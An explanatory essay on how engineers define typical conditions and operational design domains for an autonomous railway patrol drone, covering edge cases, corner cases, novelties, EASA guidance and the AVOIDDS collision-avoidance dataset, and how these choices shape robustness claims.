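# Black Swan inputs in autonomous systems: how engineers decide what is typical for a drone or robot, and what that does to robustness claims

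## Background: typical situations, rare inputs and robustness

Eagle Nest is a design for an autonomous railway security system. A drone patrols a zone of track from its own docking station and has to recognise and avoid hostile drones. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024) use Eagle Nest as a case study in safety design in *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method*. They take the case from their earlier paper, *AIC approach for intelligent systems requirements elicitation* (2024).

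No one steers an autonomous drone from moment to moment, so its safety depends on how its software interprets the camera image. Its builders will want to claim that it is robust, which roughly means that it keeps working when conditions turn bad. Before anyone can measure how much worse the drone does in unusual situations, someone has to decide which situations are normal for it. A good part of the final robustness figure depends on that decision.

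### From camera frame to detection

An input is whatever the sensors deliver at a given moment or over a short sequence, such as a camera frame or a radar return. The perception model is the trained software that turns inputs into statements like "a drone is there". Al-Shareefy and colleagues treat the patrol drone's camera perception as a single block, so it helps to look at a system with visible parts. Haldrup (2026), in a master's thesis at Aalborg University, built an interceptor against small attack drones from a Sony camera, a detector of the widely used YOLO family and a tracking filter. In a chain of that kind, a frame becomes a detection like this:

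1. The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue brightness.
2. The perception model, a neural network, puts these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic.
3. Out comes a list of boxes. Each has a position in the frame, a label such as "drone" or "bird", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
4. The software throws away every box that scores below a threshold, which the engineers have set. Whatever survives is a detection.
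5. The tracking filter links detections from frame to frame. It predicts where the object should be next and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives.

If the intruder's bounding box has a confidence score of 0.4 and the detection threshold is 0.5, the patrol drone does not respond to the intruder. A threshold below 0.4 would catch that intruder, but it would also flag some pigeons as intruders.

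Engineers train a network to do the arithmetic in the second step instead of writing it by hand. Older vision software relied on features that people specified, but a modern network derives them from examples, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. People draw a box around each object in each training image and label it. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers until the boxes the network produces lie close to the drawn ones. Haldrup tuned his detector on about 5,000 images from the field.

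The model's abilities come from its training examples, and it tends to do well on inputs close to them. If the training images show quadcopters at 40 and 80 metres, the model's output for one at 60 metres will probably fall between its outputs for those two, and so be correct. The National Academies note that safety depends on this kind of smoothness, which some machine-learning algorithms have trouble providing. Training hasn't determined the model's answer for inputs far from the examples, but the model still produces one, with a confidence score.

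Training also works against rare cases because it reduces the total error over all images. Suppose 4,900 of 5,000 images showed intruders against open sky. The easiest way to a low total would be to get those right and do badly on the other hundred. The National Academies report that trained models make more mistakes on uncommon cases than on common ones, and that some models depend on the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background. A patrol drone whose training images all had sky behind the intruder could similarly depend on the sky.

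In drone racing, a drone controlled by a trained network beat the Swiss champion by half a second. The National Academies report that after a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew such drones because the training had not carried over. The network that flew the drone depended on its training conditions as much as detection networks do.

### Why nobody can test every input

Engineers cannot test the drone on everything it might meet, because there are too many possible inputs. A colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels holds 1,228,800 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible frames has nearly three million digits. Most of those frames are visual noise that no camera on a railway will ever record, but nobody knows how to separate out the realistic ones and list them. The tests would also have to cover sequences of frames, under different combinations of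 wind, battery charge and position along the track.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the US government, argues that current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible courses of action combine in so many ways that testers cannot cover even a representative sample. Size alone does not rule out representative sampling, since pollsters sample very large populations using a register of voters or something close to one. But a drone's engineers have no register of situations to draw from, and without one it is hard to say what "representative" would mean.

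Engineers can test ordinary software with a large input space by trying the extremes. If a program accepts temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees, trying both ends and a value just beyond each will expose many faults. Al-Shareefy and colleagues point out that pictures have no such extremes, since "human" has no maximum or minimum. They mention face-recognition datasets that included no people in COVID-19 masks. Testers would not have found that gap by pushing some property of a face to its limit.

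Testing a drone by flying real intruders at it is useful but limited. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), a paper on defending ports and other coastal sites, describes low, slow targets with small signatures that approach from directions no single sensor covers well. It also says that live trials of autonomous swarms are expensive, must meet range safety rules, and cannot stage many of the cases that matter most, such as losing a sensor during an engagement.

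### What the system architect writes down

Engineers cannot test everything, so someone has to choose which conditions the system must cope with. This is the job of the system architect, the engineer or team that also decides what the system is for and how its parts fit together. Al-Shareefy and colleagues do some of this work themselves for Eagle Nest. They identified the possibility that local people might point lasers at the drone to disorient it, so they required the camera to turn away from any laser it detects and then return to its original position.

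Such choices rest on judgement, so they leave gaps. *An AIC-based approach for articulating unpredictable problems in open complex environments* (2024), by the same three authors, re-examines a camera system for avoiding mid-air collisions. Its developers had described the system's surroundings by weather, aircraft type, time of day and region. The Southampton list added birds, drones, fog and the position of the sun relative to the camera, among other things. Fog arguably falls under "weather" already, but the sun's position does not obviously do so, even though it is a familiar concern in photography.

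The architect's written set of conditions is called the operational design domain, a term best known from self-driving cars. It describes the place, weather, light, traffic and other actors the system has to work with. For the patrol drone it might read "one fenced stretch of double track, in daylight, without snow, in wind up to a stated speed, with trains, birds and maintenance crews present and small multirotor intruders in the air". Measured weaknesses can help engineers decide where to set the domain's limits. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) presents a drone-warning framework that uses several kinds of sensor. The acoustic part has a false-alarm rate of 14.7 per cent in urban noise and 8.3 per cent in quieter surroundings, and the designers intend the framework for the edges of towns and the countryside.

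A typical operational scenario is a sequence of events inside the domain that the architect expects often enough to design and test for as normal. For example, a dark quadcopter crosses the fence around midday against a clear sky, the camera frames produce several detections in a row, and the patrol drone turns away and raises the alarm.

The domain is much wider than the scenarios inside it. The illustrative one above admits small multirotor intruders in daylight and sets no limit on their colour. Any system that operates in an open world will meet novel objects even within its domain, the National Academies warn, so staying inside the boundary does not keep surprises away. It is useful to separate two sorts of input that the typical scenarios leave out:

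- An atypical input is one that somebody can name in advance but that is rare or extreme by comparison with those scenarios, such as an intruder in a dust storm.
- An unforeseen input is of a kind that nobody on the project had listed before it occurred.

The laser attack stopped being unforeseen on the day somebody wrote it down.

Robustness is how well the system maintains its performance when conditions depart from the typical. For the patrol drone, the obvious measure of performance is the detection rate, the share of real targets that the perception model reports. A drone that detects 95 per cent of intruders at noon and 90 per cent at dusk would be fairly robust to fading light. One that drops to 40 per cent would not, even if a rival product drops to 30. *DroneShield-AI* is unusually explicit that degrading less than a baseline does not make a model robust. Two of its models, built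 on simulated flight paths, lose less accuracy than their baselines when conditions shift, but under a combination of shifts both still fall to between 0.60 and 0.62, where guessing would score 0.25.

### Where "Black Swan" comes from

People in the Old World assumed that all swans were white until they came across black ones in Australia. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb named a kind of event after the bird. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan* (2007), he sets three conditions for such an event. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. Once it has happened, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

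Taleb stresses that the first condition depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who carried them out. He adds that the attacks succeeded partly because they were so unexpected. If anyone had thought the risk conceivable the day before, he argues, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. This matters for a patrol drone that guards against hostile drones, because an intruder who has studied it has every reason to pick the approach that its architect left out, whereas fog is equally likely whether or not the architect planned for it.

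Engineers have adopted the term "Black Swan" without all of the theory behind it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discusses Black Swans together with "long tail" events, the many situations that are each rare but can do great harm. Its road examples include a stop sign on a shirt, one on the side of a bus, and one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, all of which a car should disregard. These situations can be imagined in advance, so the term is being used in a looser sense, for a rare input with severe consequences. Some authors, including the Southampton group, reserve it for unforeseen inputs.

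### The camouflaged drone

Suppose the architect's typical scenarios cover ordinary dark or white drones but not camouflaged ones, perhaps because nobody has ever reported one on the line. An intruder then paints a drone matt green and brown and flies it low along the embankment, so that the camera's view behind it is brambles instead of sky. This case is hypothetical, and the Eagle Nest paper includes lasers but no camouflage.

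The people who collect training images and the testers both work from the architect's scenarios, which include no camouflaged drones, so neither the training images nor the test images show any. If a camouflaged drone did appear in a training image by accident, the annotator drawing the boxes might well overlook it, and a correct detection at that spot would then count as an error during training. The National Academies list missing boxes among the labelling mistakes that can damage performance. With camouflage these mistakes would not be random, because a pattern that hides the drone from the camera will often hide it from the annotator too.

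Suppose, again as an illustration, that the perception model detects 96 of the 100 intruders in the test images. The detection rate of 96 per cent is correct for those images, but it would be the same whether the model could detect every camouflaged drone or none, because the images contain no camouflaged drones. Adding test images taken in rain and at dusk makes the figure more informative about those conditions, but not about camouflage. Any average over conditions gives each one a condition weight, which is the share of all encounters that the engineers assume to fall under it. A condition missing from the list has a weight of zero.

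A run-time monitor, a separate check that flags unfamiliar inputs or behaviour during operation, may not help much here, because a frame containing a well-camouflaged drone looks like an ordinary picture of an embankment. Operating experience is also slow to correct the figure. An operator finds out within minutes if the patrol drone raises the alarm over a crow, but if it misses an intruder, the log shows an uneventful patrol, which a reviewer will probably count as a success.

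## Writing down the typical operating conditions

In the camouflage example the gap was in the architect's list of conditions. Writing such a list takes five steps, though few projects keep them neatly apart:

1. State the mission, including what counts as failure.
2. List the factors that can change an input.
3. Give each factor a range that somebody can measure.
4. Decide which combinations of values are normal.
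5. Record who made each decision and on what evidence.

### The patrol drone's conditions

The patrol drone's mission is to notice an intruding drone early enough to turn away and raise the alarm. The minimum detection distance depends on how fast the intruder approaches and how long the patrol drone takes to respond. For example, if an intruder flies straight at the patrol drone at 15 metres per second, and the patrol drone needs four seconds to confirm a detection and move, the intruder covers 60 metres in that time. A detection at 50 metres would be too late, even if the perception model's confidence is high.

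An engineer can find the factors by tracing the path of light to the camera and listing what can vary at each stage. The sun's height and direction change through the day and the year. The air may hold rain, dust or fog. The intruder that reflects the light has a size, a colour and a speed, and light from whatever lies behind it also reaches the camera. The lens may be dirty, and the drone shakes in the wind. This method works well for physical factors but badly for those that depend on people's motives, and it would never have turned up the lasers in the Eagle Nest case.

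A range needs units, as in "visibility of at least 1 kilometre at the nearest weather station". "Good visibility" is not a range, because two people looking out of the same window can disagree about it.

All values in the table below are invented for illustration. The "allowed" column gives the limits of the operational design domain, and the "typical" column gives the part of that domain that counts as normal.

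| Factor | Allowed | Typical | Evidence | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Sunrise to sunset | Sun more than 10° above the horizon | Almanac | Architect |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, visibility over 1 km, no snow | Dry, visibility over 5 km | Ten years of weather records | Architect |
| Wind | Up to 10 m/s | Up to 6 m/s | Weather records, flight logs | Flight engineer |
| Background behind the intruder | Sky, trees, embankment, trains | Sky | 200 hours of patrol video | Perception engineer |
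| Intruder | Small multirotor, any colour | Dark or white quadcopter | Four past incidents, expert opinion | Railway's security officer |
| Distance to the intruder | 20 to 120 m | 60 to 100 m | Calculation from the mission | Architect |
| Other moving things | Trains, birds, maintenance crews | One train or a few birds | Timetable, patrol video | Perception engineer |

The evidence varies a lot in quality. Weather records cover many years, and nobody collected them with the drone in mind, so they give a fair idea of how often it rains. But a station on an airfield ten kilometres away will not register fog in a railway cutting. Flight logs come from the right place, but they only cover conditions in which somebody chose to fly. If the operator keeps the drone docked whenever the wind exceeds 8 metres per second, the logs will contain no strong wind, and an engineer who estimates typical wind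 from them will conclude that strong wind is rare. Expert opinion is the only one of these sources that can cover events that have not happened yet, but it gives little information about how often they will happen.

The intruder row has the least evidence behind it. Even if one intruder in five had been camouflaged, a sample of four would contain no camouflaged drones about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The real chance of missing them is higher, because camouflaged drones are harder to notice and an unnoticed intruder is never recorded as an incident. A reader who sees "four past incidents" beside the entry can recognise how weak the evidence is. Without the evidence column, "dark or white quadcopter" would seem as well supported as the sunrise times.

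The architect still has to decide how to combine the rows. The simplest rule counts a situation as typical only if every factor is in its typical range. With seven rows and two bands in each (typical, or allowed but not typical), there are 128 combinations, and only one counts as typical. If each factor stayed in its typical range 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all seven would do so together in 48 per cent of encounters. The rule would therefore class more than half of the drone's encounters as atypical, even though no single row looks strict.

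Real factors are not independent of each other. On a line that runs from east to west, the low sun lines up almost exactly with the track at the start and end of the day around the equinoxes. A drone facing east along the track then flies into glare every clear morning for weeks. The table puts a low sun outside the typical range, but a drone that patrols at dawn meets it routinely. The architect can fix this by adding an entry for a low sun combined with a camera that faces it, so the testers know they need images of that combination.

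### What official guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives military test teams non-binding advice, but its reasons for emphasizing requirements apply to any autonomous machine. A human pilot fills gaps in a specification as they come up. When a system acts physically without human control, the Department argues, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. They have to fill the gaps in writing beforehand.

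According to the department, engineers often write down operating conditions badly. The first difficulty it lists is that requirements for autonomous behaviour are "often too broad or too narrow", and often also incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. "The drone shall detect intruders in all weather" would be too broad, since no finite number of flights could support it and each tester would have to decide what "all weather" means. "The drone shall detect a dark quadcopter at 80 metres against a clear sky" is narrow enough to test in an afternoon, but passing would be little evidence that the drone can detect an intruder in front of an embankment.

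A single specification can have both faults. The claim in the illustrative table covers intruders of every colour, but the table's typical column will provide evidence about only two colours.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes into more detail about what an applicant should write down. In the latest final issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA describes the conditions at two levels. The *operational domain* covers the whole system. The *operational design domain* covers only the part that contains the trained model, along with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. (For self-driving cars, the second term usually covers the whole vehicle.) EASA wants both because a description that suits the whole aircraft is too coarse for choosing training data.

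A wind limit of "up to 10 metres per second" is sensible for the patrol drone as an aircraft, but its perception model has no input for wind. In wind, the model receives blurred frames and a tilted horizon. Its limit therefore has to be written as something like "blur of up to so many pixels and a tilt of up to so many degrees", and someone has to fly the drone in wind to find those numbers.

EASA expects the operational domain to form part of a *concept of operations*, a document that describes who uses the system, for which tasks, in which scenarios and under which limits and assumptions. Two of its demands apply to the table above. The applicant should say where the range of one condition depends on the value of another, as with the low sun. The scenarios should also include degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as it should. For the patrol drone, that might mean a patrol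 with a dirty lens, which has no row in the table.

In EASA's scheme, the model-level domain then guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of sensor data once the system is in service. EASA calls a correct and complete definition of this domain a precondition for good datasets. Completeness is hard to achieve, and developers still have much to work out in getting from the concept of operations to a finished domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes that developers first produce the concept of operations, the operational domain and a breakdown of the system's functions, and then derive the trained component's domain from those three documents. Its worked example is collision avoidance.

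The guidance may not cover the patrol drone. The 2024 issue deals with systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and it leaves advanced automation, which includes a drone that nobody steers, for later. EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). That draft extends the guidance to operations in which the human user is remote or absent, as EASA (2026) explained when it invited comments until 12 August. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Neither proposal was final when the authorities met in September.

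The conference paper lists a few questions that an authority might ask an applicant, and a railway company buying a drone could ask them too. EASA suggests asking where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should *not* be used for. The last question is useful because a list of permitted conditions rarely answers it. For example, the table above explicitly rules out snow, but readers have to infer that nobody has considered fixed-wing intruders.

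### How a condition becomes a share of the images

Two or three more documents usually come between the architect's table and the training images, and a condition can be left out along the way. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, presented at a German aerospace congress in 2025, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, all of Airbus Defence and Space, trace two hypothetical military systems from their first requirements to their datasets. They stress that the examples are only illustrative.

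One of the systems uses a tanker aircraft's cameras to find the fighter that has come to refuel. It must work in clear and cloudy skies. For the machine-learning component, the engineers refine this requirement into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. Each condition must make up 25 per cent of the images in the datasets, and every image is labelled with its lighting. Anyone can later select the cloudy-morning images, for example, and check how the model performs on them.

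In the example, "clear and cloudy sky" could include the night, but the four lighting conditions do not. Nobody explicitly excluded night refuelling, but there are no images of it. The engineers also sort the images into the four groups by average brightness, which can't distinguish a dull morning from an equally dull afternoon.

The other system recognises military targets from a drone with an infrared sensor. The system requirement names desert, mountains, towns, coasts and forests. The refined list for the component names snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and towns, and each gets 20 per cent of the images. This second list adds snow, perhaps because a separate requirement demands operation in all four seasons, but it omits desert. The engineers may have meant "rocks" to cover desert, but a colleague who collects images from the second list has no reason to include a sand dune. The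 main test images follow the same quotas, so they wouldn't expose the omission either. The development process that de Cacqueray and colleagues follow includes a review in which someone compares each level of requirements with the one above, and that person should notice that desert is missing.

The patrol drone's typical conditions could lose the embankment in the same way, if the instructions to the people collecting images replaced "sky, trees, embankment, trains" with "sky, vegetation, trains". The word "vegetation" covers brambles on an embankment but not bare ballast.

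The quotas specify how many images of each kind the engineers want, not how often the system will encounter each kind. An equal split makes sense for training, because a model needs enough examples of every condition to learn it. But the average score on an equally split test set predicts performance in service only if the system also encounters the conditions equally often.

### AVOIDDS

For a choice of conditions with measured results, the best-documented case here is a dataset for avoiding mid-air collisions. It is the camera system whose list of surroundings the Southampton group later extended. Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *AVOIDDS*, used a flight simulator to produce 72,000 images of other aircraft as a camera on board would record them. They varied four main conditions:

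- **Weather:** clear sky, high cirrus, scattered cloud, broken cloud, overcast and stratus, with 12,000 images each.
- **Aircraft type:** a Cessna Skyhawk, a King Air C90 and a Boeing 737-800, with 24,000 images each.
- **Region:** the surroundings of airports in Palo Alto, Reno, Boston and Oshkosh, with 18,000 images each.
- **Time of day:** a random moment between 08:00 and 17:00.

They also varied the distance and relative position of the two aircraft. They drew the distance from a probability distribution with an average of about 400 metres for the smaller types and 600 for the Boeing, to allow for its size.

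Every image is dated 1 January, so the simulated sun stays at its midwinter height. A model could perform badly under a high summer sun, and testing it on this dataset would not reveal the problem. The dataset also has no night images. Smyers and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they have covered all the conditions aircraft will meet, and that the gap between simulated and real images needs more study.

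The work is useful for the question of typical conditions because the researchers trained two models of the same design, one on the full range of conditions and the other only on what they called nominal conditions. They defined nominal as Palo Alto between 08:00 and 15:00, with a clear sky, high cirrus or scattered cloud. The nominal set contained 6,944 images, roughly a tenth of the whole. They then tested both models on images from the full range.

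The table below gives some of the results. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are real aircraft. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the aircraft with fewer false alarms, measured across all confidence thresholds.

| Test images | Training | Precision | Detection rate | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full range | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.866 |
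| All | Nominal only | 0.884 | 0.928 | 0.764 |
| Clear sky | Full range | 0.991 | 0.905 | 0.856 |
| Clear sky | Nominal only | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.687 |
| High cirrus | Full range | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| High cirrus | Nominal only | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.827 |

The narrowly trained model is clearly worse on the combined score but slightly better on detection rate alone, at 92.8 per cent against 90.7. However, about 12 in every 100 of its detections are false alarms, compared with fewer than one in 100 for the other model. A railway company that required only a minimum detection rate could end up choosing the model trained on data from one airport in good weather. The mission statement in the first step therefore has to specify how serious a false alarm is, as well as how serious a miss is.

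The two models score about the same around Palo Alto, but, as one would expect, the narrow model falls well behind in the three regions missing from its training images. Its score also drops sharply after 15:00, when some of the images are dark, while the model trained on late-afternoon images holds up better. Both models do worse as the distance grows, and both do best on the Boeing, probably because it is the largest of the three aircraft.

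Both models scored lower in clear weather than under most kinds of cloud, which Smyers and colleagues had not anticipated. They suggest that an aircraft may blend into the terrain more when the air is completely clear, or that cloud provides a pale background against which it stands out. Neither explanation has been tested. If the first is right, an aircraft in ordinary paint was mildly camouflaged in weather that a sensible architect would have listed as typical and easy.

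A typical condition is not necessarily easy for the model, and expert opinion is a much better guide to what is typical than to what is easy. A pilot knows how often the sky is clear around Palo Alto, but engineers need to measure whether a clear sky helps a particular neural network.

Each slice fixes one factor and averages over the others, so it can hide poor performance on one combination of conditions if the model does well on the rest. The clear-sky images, for example, come from all four regions and all hours, and three quarters of them show places that the narrow model had never seen. Its score of 0.687 on those images therefore doesn't show that it failed in its own training conditions.

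To test combinations of conditions, Smyers and colleagues then simulated whole encounters, in which the camera's detections feed a system that tells the aircraft to climb or descend. Six kinds of weather, four regions, four periods of the day and three aircraft types make 288 combinations, and they ran 30 encounters for each, 8,640 in all. They set up every encounter so that, without evasive action, the two aircraft would come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. One more factor with three values, such as the season, would have raised the total to 25,920.

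Both models again did worst in late afternoon, this time with the highest rate of near-collisions. The Boeing was the easiest aircraft to detect, but its rate of near-collisions was between those of the two smaller types. A condition can therefore seem harmless when engineers score single images but still matter when the whole system acts on them. This is a reason to keep factors such as the intruder's speed on the patrol drone's list, even if they make no difference to the detection rate.

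### Narrow and broad domains

Training one model on nominal conditions took 6.5 hours, while training the other on the full range took 73. Limiting the domain to one region, three kinds of cloud and three periods of the day also reduces testing, leaving 27 of the 288 combinations. An operator who flew only around Palo Alto, before three o'clock and in light cloud, would get about the same performance with much less training and testing.

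But few operators can promise that. An aircraft that met conditions in the same proportions as the dataset would be outside the nominal set about nine times in ten. A narrow domain makes the claim easier to prove, but the system will be outside it more often, and someone then has to decide whether to stop the operation or continue without evidence that the claim holds.

For a patrol drone, stopping means staying in the dock. Suppose the wind on the line exceeds 10 metres per second on 30 days a year and 6 metres per second on 110. Lowering the limit from 10 to 6 would greatly reduce the testing engineers have to do in rough air, but it would also ground the drone on 80 more days a year, when the railway would need guards or go without patrols. If the architect works for the drone's maker, the maker benefits from less testing while the customer loses patrols. That alone is a good reason to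 record who set the limit. It also matters whether anyone can tell when the drone is operating outside the limit. This is fairly easy with wind, but fog can form at one end of the zone while the weather station still reports good visibility.

A limit on the operating domain protects the drone only if the operator can enforce it. In the table above, light, weather and wind are conditions in which the operator can decide not to fly, for example when it snows, so their limits can reasonably be narrow if the railway accepts the lost days. The intruder's colour, its distance and the background it flies against are largely up to the intruder, so their limits should be broad. If the architect wrote "dark or white intruders only" into the domain, the robustness claim would become easier to prove, but the drone would be just as exposed to camouflaged intruders. If the drone performs badly in some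 part of the broad range, it is better to report the weakness than to define it out of the domain.

An intruder could also exploit the limits on flying, because anyone watching the line will notice that the drone stays in its dock on windy days.

### Leaving out the adversary

The list of typical conditions also records whether to allow for an opponent, and another railway project decided not to. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) describe how to build a safety case for a driverless regional train, using the component that picks out the track in a camera image. They regard measuring an AI system's overall robustness as generally impractical, so they break it down into robustness against specific conditions. They derive six groups of conditions from the operational design domain: sensor noise, difficult light, problems on the outside of the sensor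 such as dust or droplets, bad weather, partly hidden objects, and geometrical changes to the image.

For each condition *i* the team assembles a set of test images, *Dᵢ*, and agrees on a minimum score, *vᵢ*. The requirement is then

*PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ* for every *i*,

where *PI* is the performance measure, in this case how well the area that the model marks as track overlaps with the real track. The minimum can differ between conditions, depending on how likely and how serious each one is. An average would let a good result in dim light make up for a bad one in rain, and this rule does not. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it is hard to claim the list of conditions is complete, and they call for a separate search for conditions that nobody has named.

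Schnitzer and colleagues intentionally leave out attacks on the camera image. The project's risk analysis had put the likelihood of somebody crafting images to mislead the train at negligible, and they also cite doubts among researchers about the technical benefit of testing for such attacks. Their method requires a written argument for the exclusion, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and the railway. This properly fulfils the fifth step of the procedure, because someone who disagrees later can find the reason and challenge it.

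The reason may well be sound for the train, but copying it into the patrol drone's file would be a mistake, even if the drone guarded the same track. The drone exists because the railway expects hostile drones, and camouflage paint is much easier to produce than a carefully computed image.

An architect who plans for an adversary needs to know what adversaries do, but the people who know may not be allowed to say. De Cacqueray and colleagues see this as a particular difficulty of military projects. The customer keeps operational details secret, so the engineers define the domain incompletely or wrongly. They then collect the wrong data and check the model against the wrong requirements. Among other remedies, the researchers suggest involving the customer in training and generating synthetic images to cover what the real ones lack. They also expect opponents to change their methods, for instance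 by using decoys or infrared jammers, faster than a civil certification process would allow engineers to update the system.

A railway company's security officer might give the drone's maker a one-line summary of each of the four past incidents but withhold the full reports, to avoid revealing a weak spot in the fence. The entry "dark or white quadcopter" would then be based on reports that nobody building the drone had read.

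## Sorting unusual inputs into kinds

Unusual inputs turn up in tests, in incident reports and in conversations with railway staff. With a table of conditions to compare them against, an engineer can sort them, and the sorting matters because different kinds need different work. One input may call for more training images, while another calls for a rule that keeps the drone in its dock. Four questions are enough for most inputs:

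1. Is the input inside the stated ranges?
2. Is it rare on one factor, or on several at once?
3. Had anyone listed it before it occurred?
4. How bad is a wrong response?

An engineer can read the ranges off the table. To judge whether an input is rare, the engineer also needs figures for how often each value occurs and a cut-off, which in this example is an invented 5 per cent of encounters. Every entry in the architect's list should be dated. Otherwise, nobody can tell after an accident whether an input such as "lasers" was already on the list or was added afterwards.

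An engineer grading a wrong response has to consider what the railway would lose. An alarm over a crow wastes a guard's time, but a missed intruder might destroy the patrol drone or drop something on the track. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators of advanced AI accept only lower probabilities for more extreme risks. They cite the International Civil Aviation Organization, which applies the same principle and grades severity in five steps from negligible to catastrophic.

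### EASA's terms

In the annex to its 2024 guidance, EASA defines four terms that help answer the questions about ranges and rarity. Its "parameters" are the factors in the architect's table, restated for the trained component.

- An **edge case** is a situation in which one parameter has a value that rarely occurs.
- A **corner case** involves at least two parameters and is rare on all of them.
- An **outlier** is outside the range of at least one parameter.
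- A **novelty** is inside every stated range, but would have been outside the domain if the architect had described it correctly, with at least one more parameter.

An edge case in this sense need not be near the end of a range. A train behind the intruder is an edge case if it is rare, even though "train" is neither the smallest nor the largest kind of background.

Other engineers use the same words differently. Koskinen and Barnard (2021) collected definitions from reference works for a discussion of automated driving. Under one, a corner case combines several conditions at extreme levels, each still within its range. Under another, from a statistics handbook, an outlier is an observation abnormally far from the rest of a sample, and the analyst decides what counts as abnormal. If it snows on 40 days a year along the line, a statistician might not call a snowy day an outlier, but it is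 one under EASA's definition because the illustrative domain excludes snow.

Confusing these meanings can distort a test. EASA's guidance lets engineers keep, cap or sometimes remove outliers when they prepare data. An engineer using the statistical meaning might delete the few images of an intruder in front of a train because they look unlike the others. Those images belong in the test because the domain includes trains, and removing them may well raise the score.

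The annex also covers *inliers*, values that belong outside the domain but end up inside it through an error in handling the data. Suppose somebody records an intruder's distance as 60 metres when it is 60 feet. The true distance is 18 metres, below the illustrative minimum of 20, but the recorded value falls within the typical range.

An *infeasible corner case* is a corner case that the system is not intended to handle. Despite the name, it can be physically possible. If the architect decides that the drone will not fly in rain when the wind exceeds 8 metres per second, light rain with a wind of 9 metres per second is outside the domain, although the table allows each condition separately.

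EASA defines rarity one parameter at a time, so its terms for unusual inputs don't cover some difficult combinations. One example is a white quadcopter under white cloud. In the illustrative table, a white quadcopter is a typical intruder and sky is the typical background, and an overcast day can be dry with good visibility. None of these values is rare, so the frame counts as nominal data under EASA's definition, even though the intruder may be almost invisible. The architect could fix this by adding a parameter for the contrast between the intruder and its background. If low contrast is rare, the frame then becomes an edge case.

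### Five inputs for the patrol drone

The table below applies the terms to five inputs. "Dusk" means the last half-hour before sunset, because the illustrative domain ends at sunset. Ten minutes after sunset, the same intruder would be an outlier. The second row assumes the architect has added an entry for a camera facing a low sun.

The last column uses the scheme of ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which divides scenarios into four areas: known and not hazardous, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and not hazardous. In this illustration, the patrol drone detects intruders well at dusk but performs badly in the other four cases. The laser and the camouflaged drone are classified as they would be before anyone had thought of them.

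| Input | Ranges and rarity | EASA's term | Listed? | Result of a wrong response | ISO 21448 area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark quadcopter at dusk | Inside; rare light | Edge case | Yes | Missed intruder | Known, not hazardous |
| Dark quadcopter in dusk, rain and backlight together | Inside; rare on all three | Corner case | Each factor, but not the combination | Missed intruder | Unknown, hazardous |
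| Snow | Outside the weather range | Outlier | Yes, as an exclusion | Drone patrols with poor detection | Known, hazardous |
| Laser aimed at the camera | Inside, because no row covers lasers | Novelty | No | Drone flies on with a dazzled camera | Unknown, hazardous |
| Camouflaged drone against the embankment | Inside ("any colour"); rare colour and background | Corner case | No | Missed intruder | Unknown, hazardous |

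The frequency of a corner case is hard to work out from the frequencies of its parts. Suppose 4 per cent of encounters happen at dusk, 3 per cent in rain and 2 per cent with the sun behind the intruder. If these conditions were independent, all three would occur together about once in 42,000 encounters. But the sun is behind a distant intruder mainly when the sun is low. If every backlit encounter happened at dusk, and rain was independent of both, the combination would occur about once in 1,700 encounters, or 25 times as often. Rain clouds usually hide the sun, though, which makes the combination rarer. So the engineer has to look for the combination itself in weather records and patrol video.

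The laser changes category once the architect adds a row for it. If the row excludes lasers, the next laser is an outlier. If the row allows lasers up to a certain brightness, the next one may be an edge case. Under either label, the drone's camera remains just as vulnerable until an engineer addresses the problem, as the Southampton group did by requiring the camera to turn away.

The camouflaged drone is different because the table already includes it under "any colour". An input can therefore be inside the domain and still be unforeseen.

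Camouflaged intruders may become more common because the drone misses them, whereas the frequency of snow doesn't depend on how well the drone copes with it. If one intruder gets past a patrol drone using green paint, others may copy the idea, and soon most intruders could be camouflaged. They would no longer be edge cases or corner cases, though the model would still miss them at the same rate. Engineers should therefore be careful about ranking inputs by past frequency when an opponent chooses them.

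The ISO areas help engineers plan their work. They can move a scenario from unknown to known by adding it to a list, but making a hazardous scenario safe requires new training images, another sensor or a change in the operating rules. Some unknown scenarios need no work, such as a party balloon that drifts over the fence and that the perception model correctly ignores.

### Whether pictures have edges

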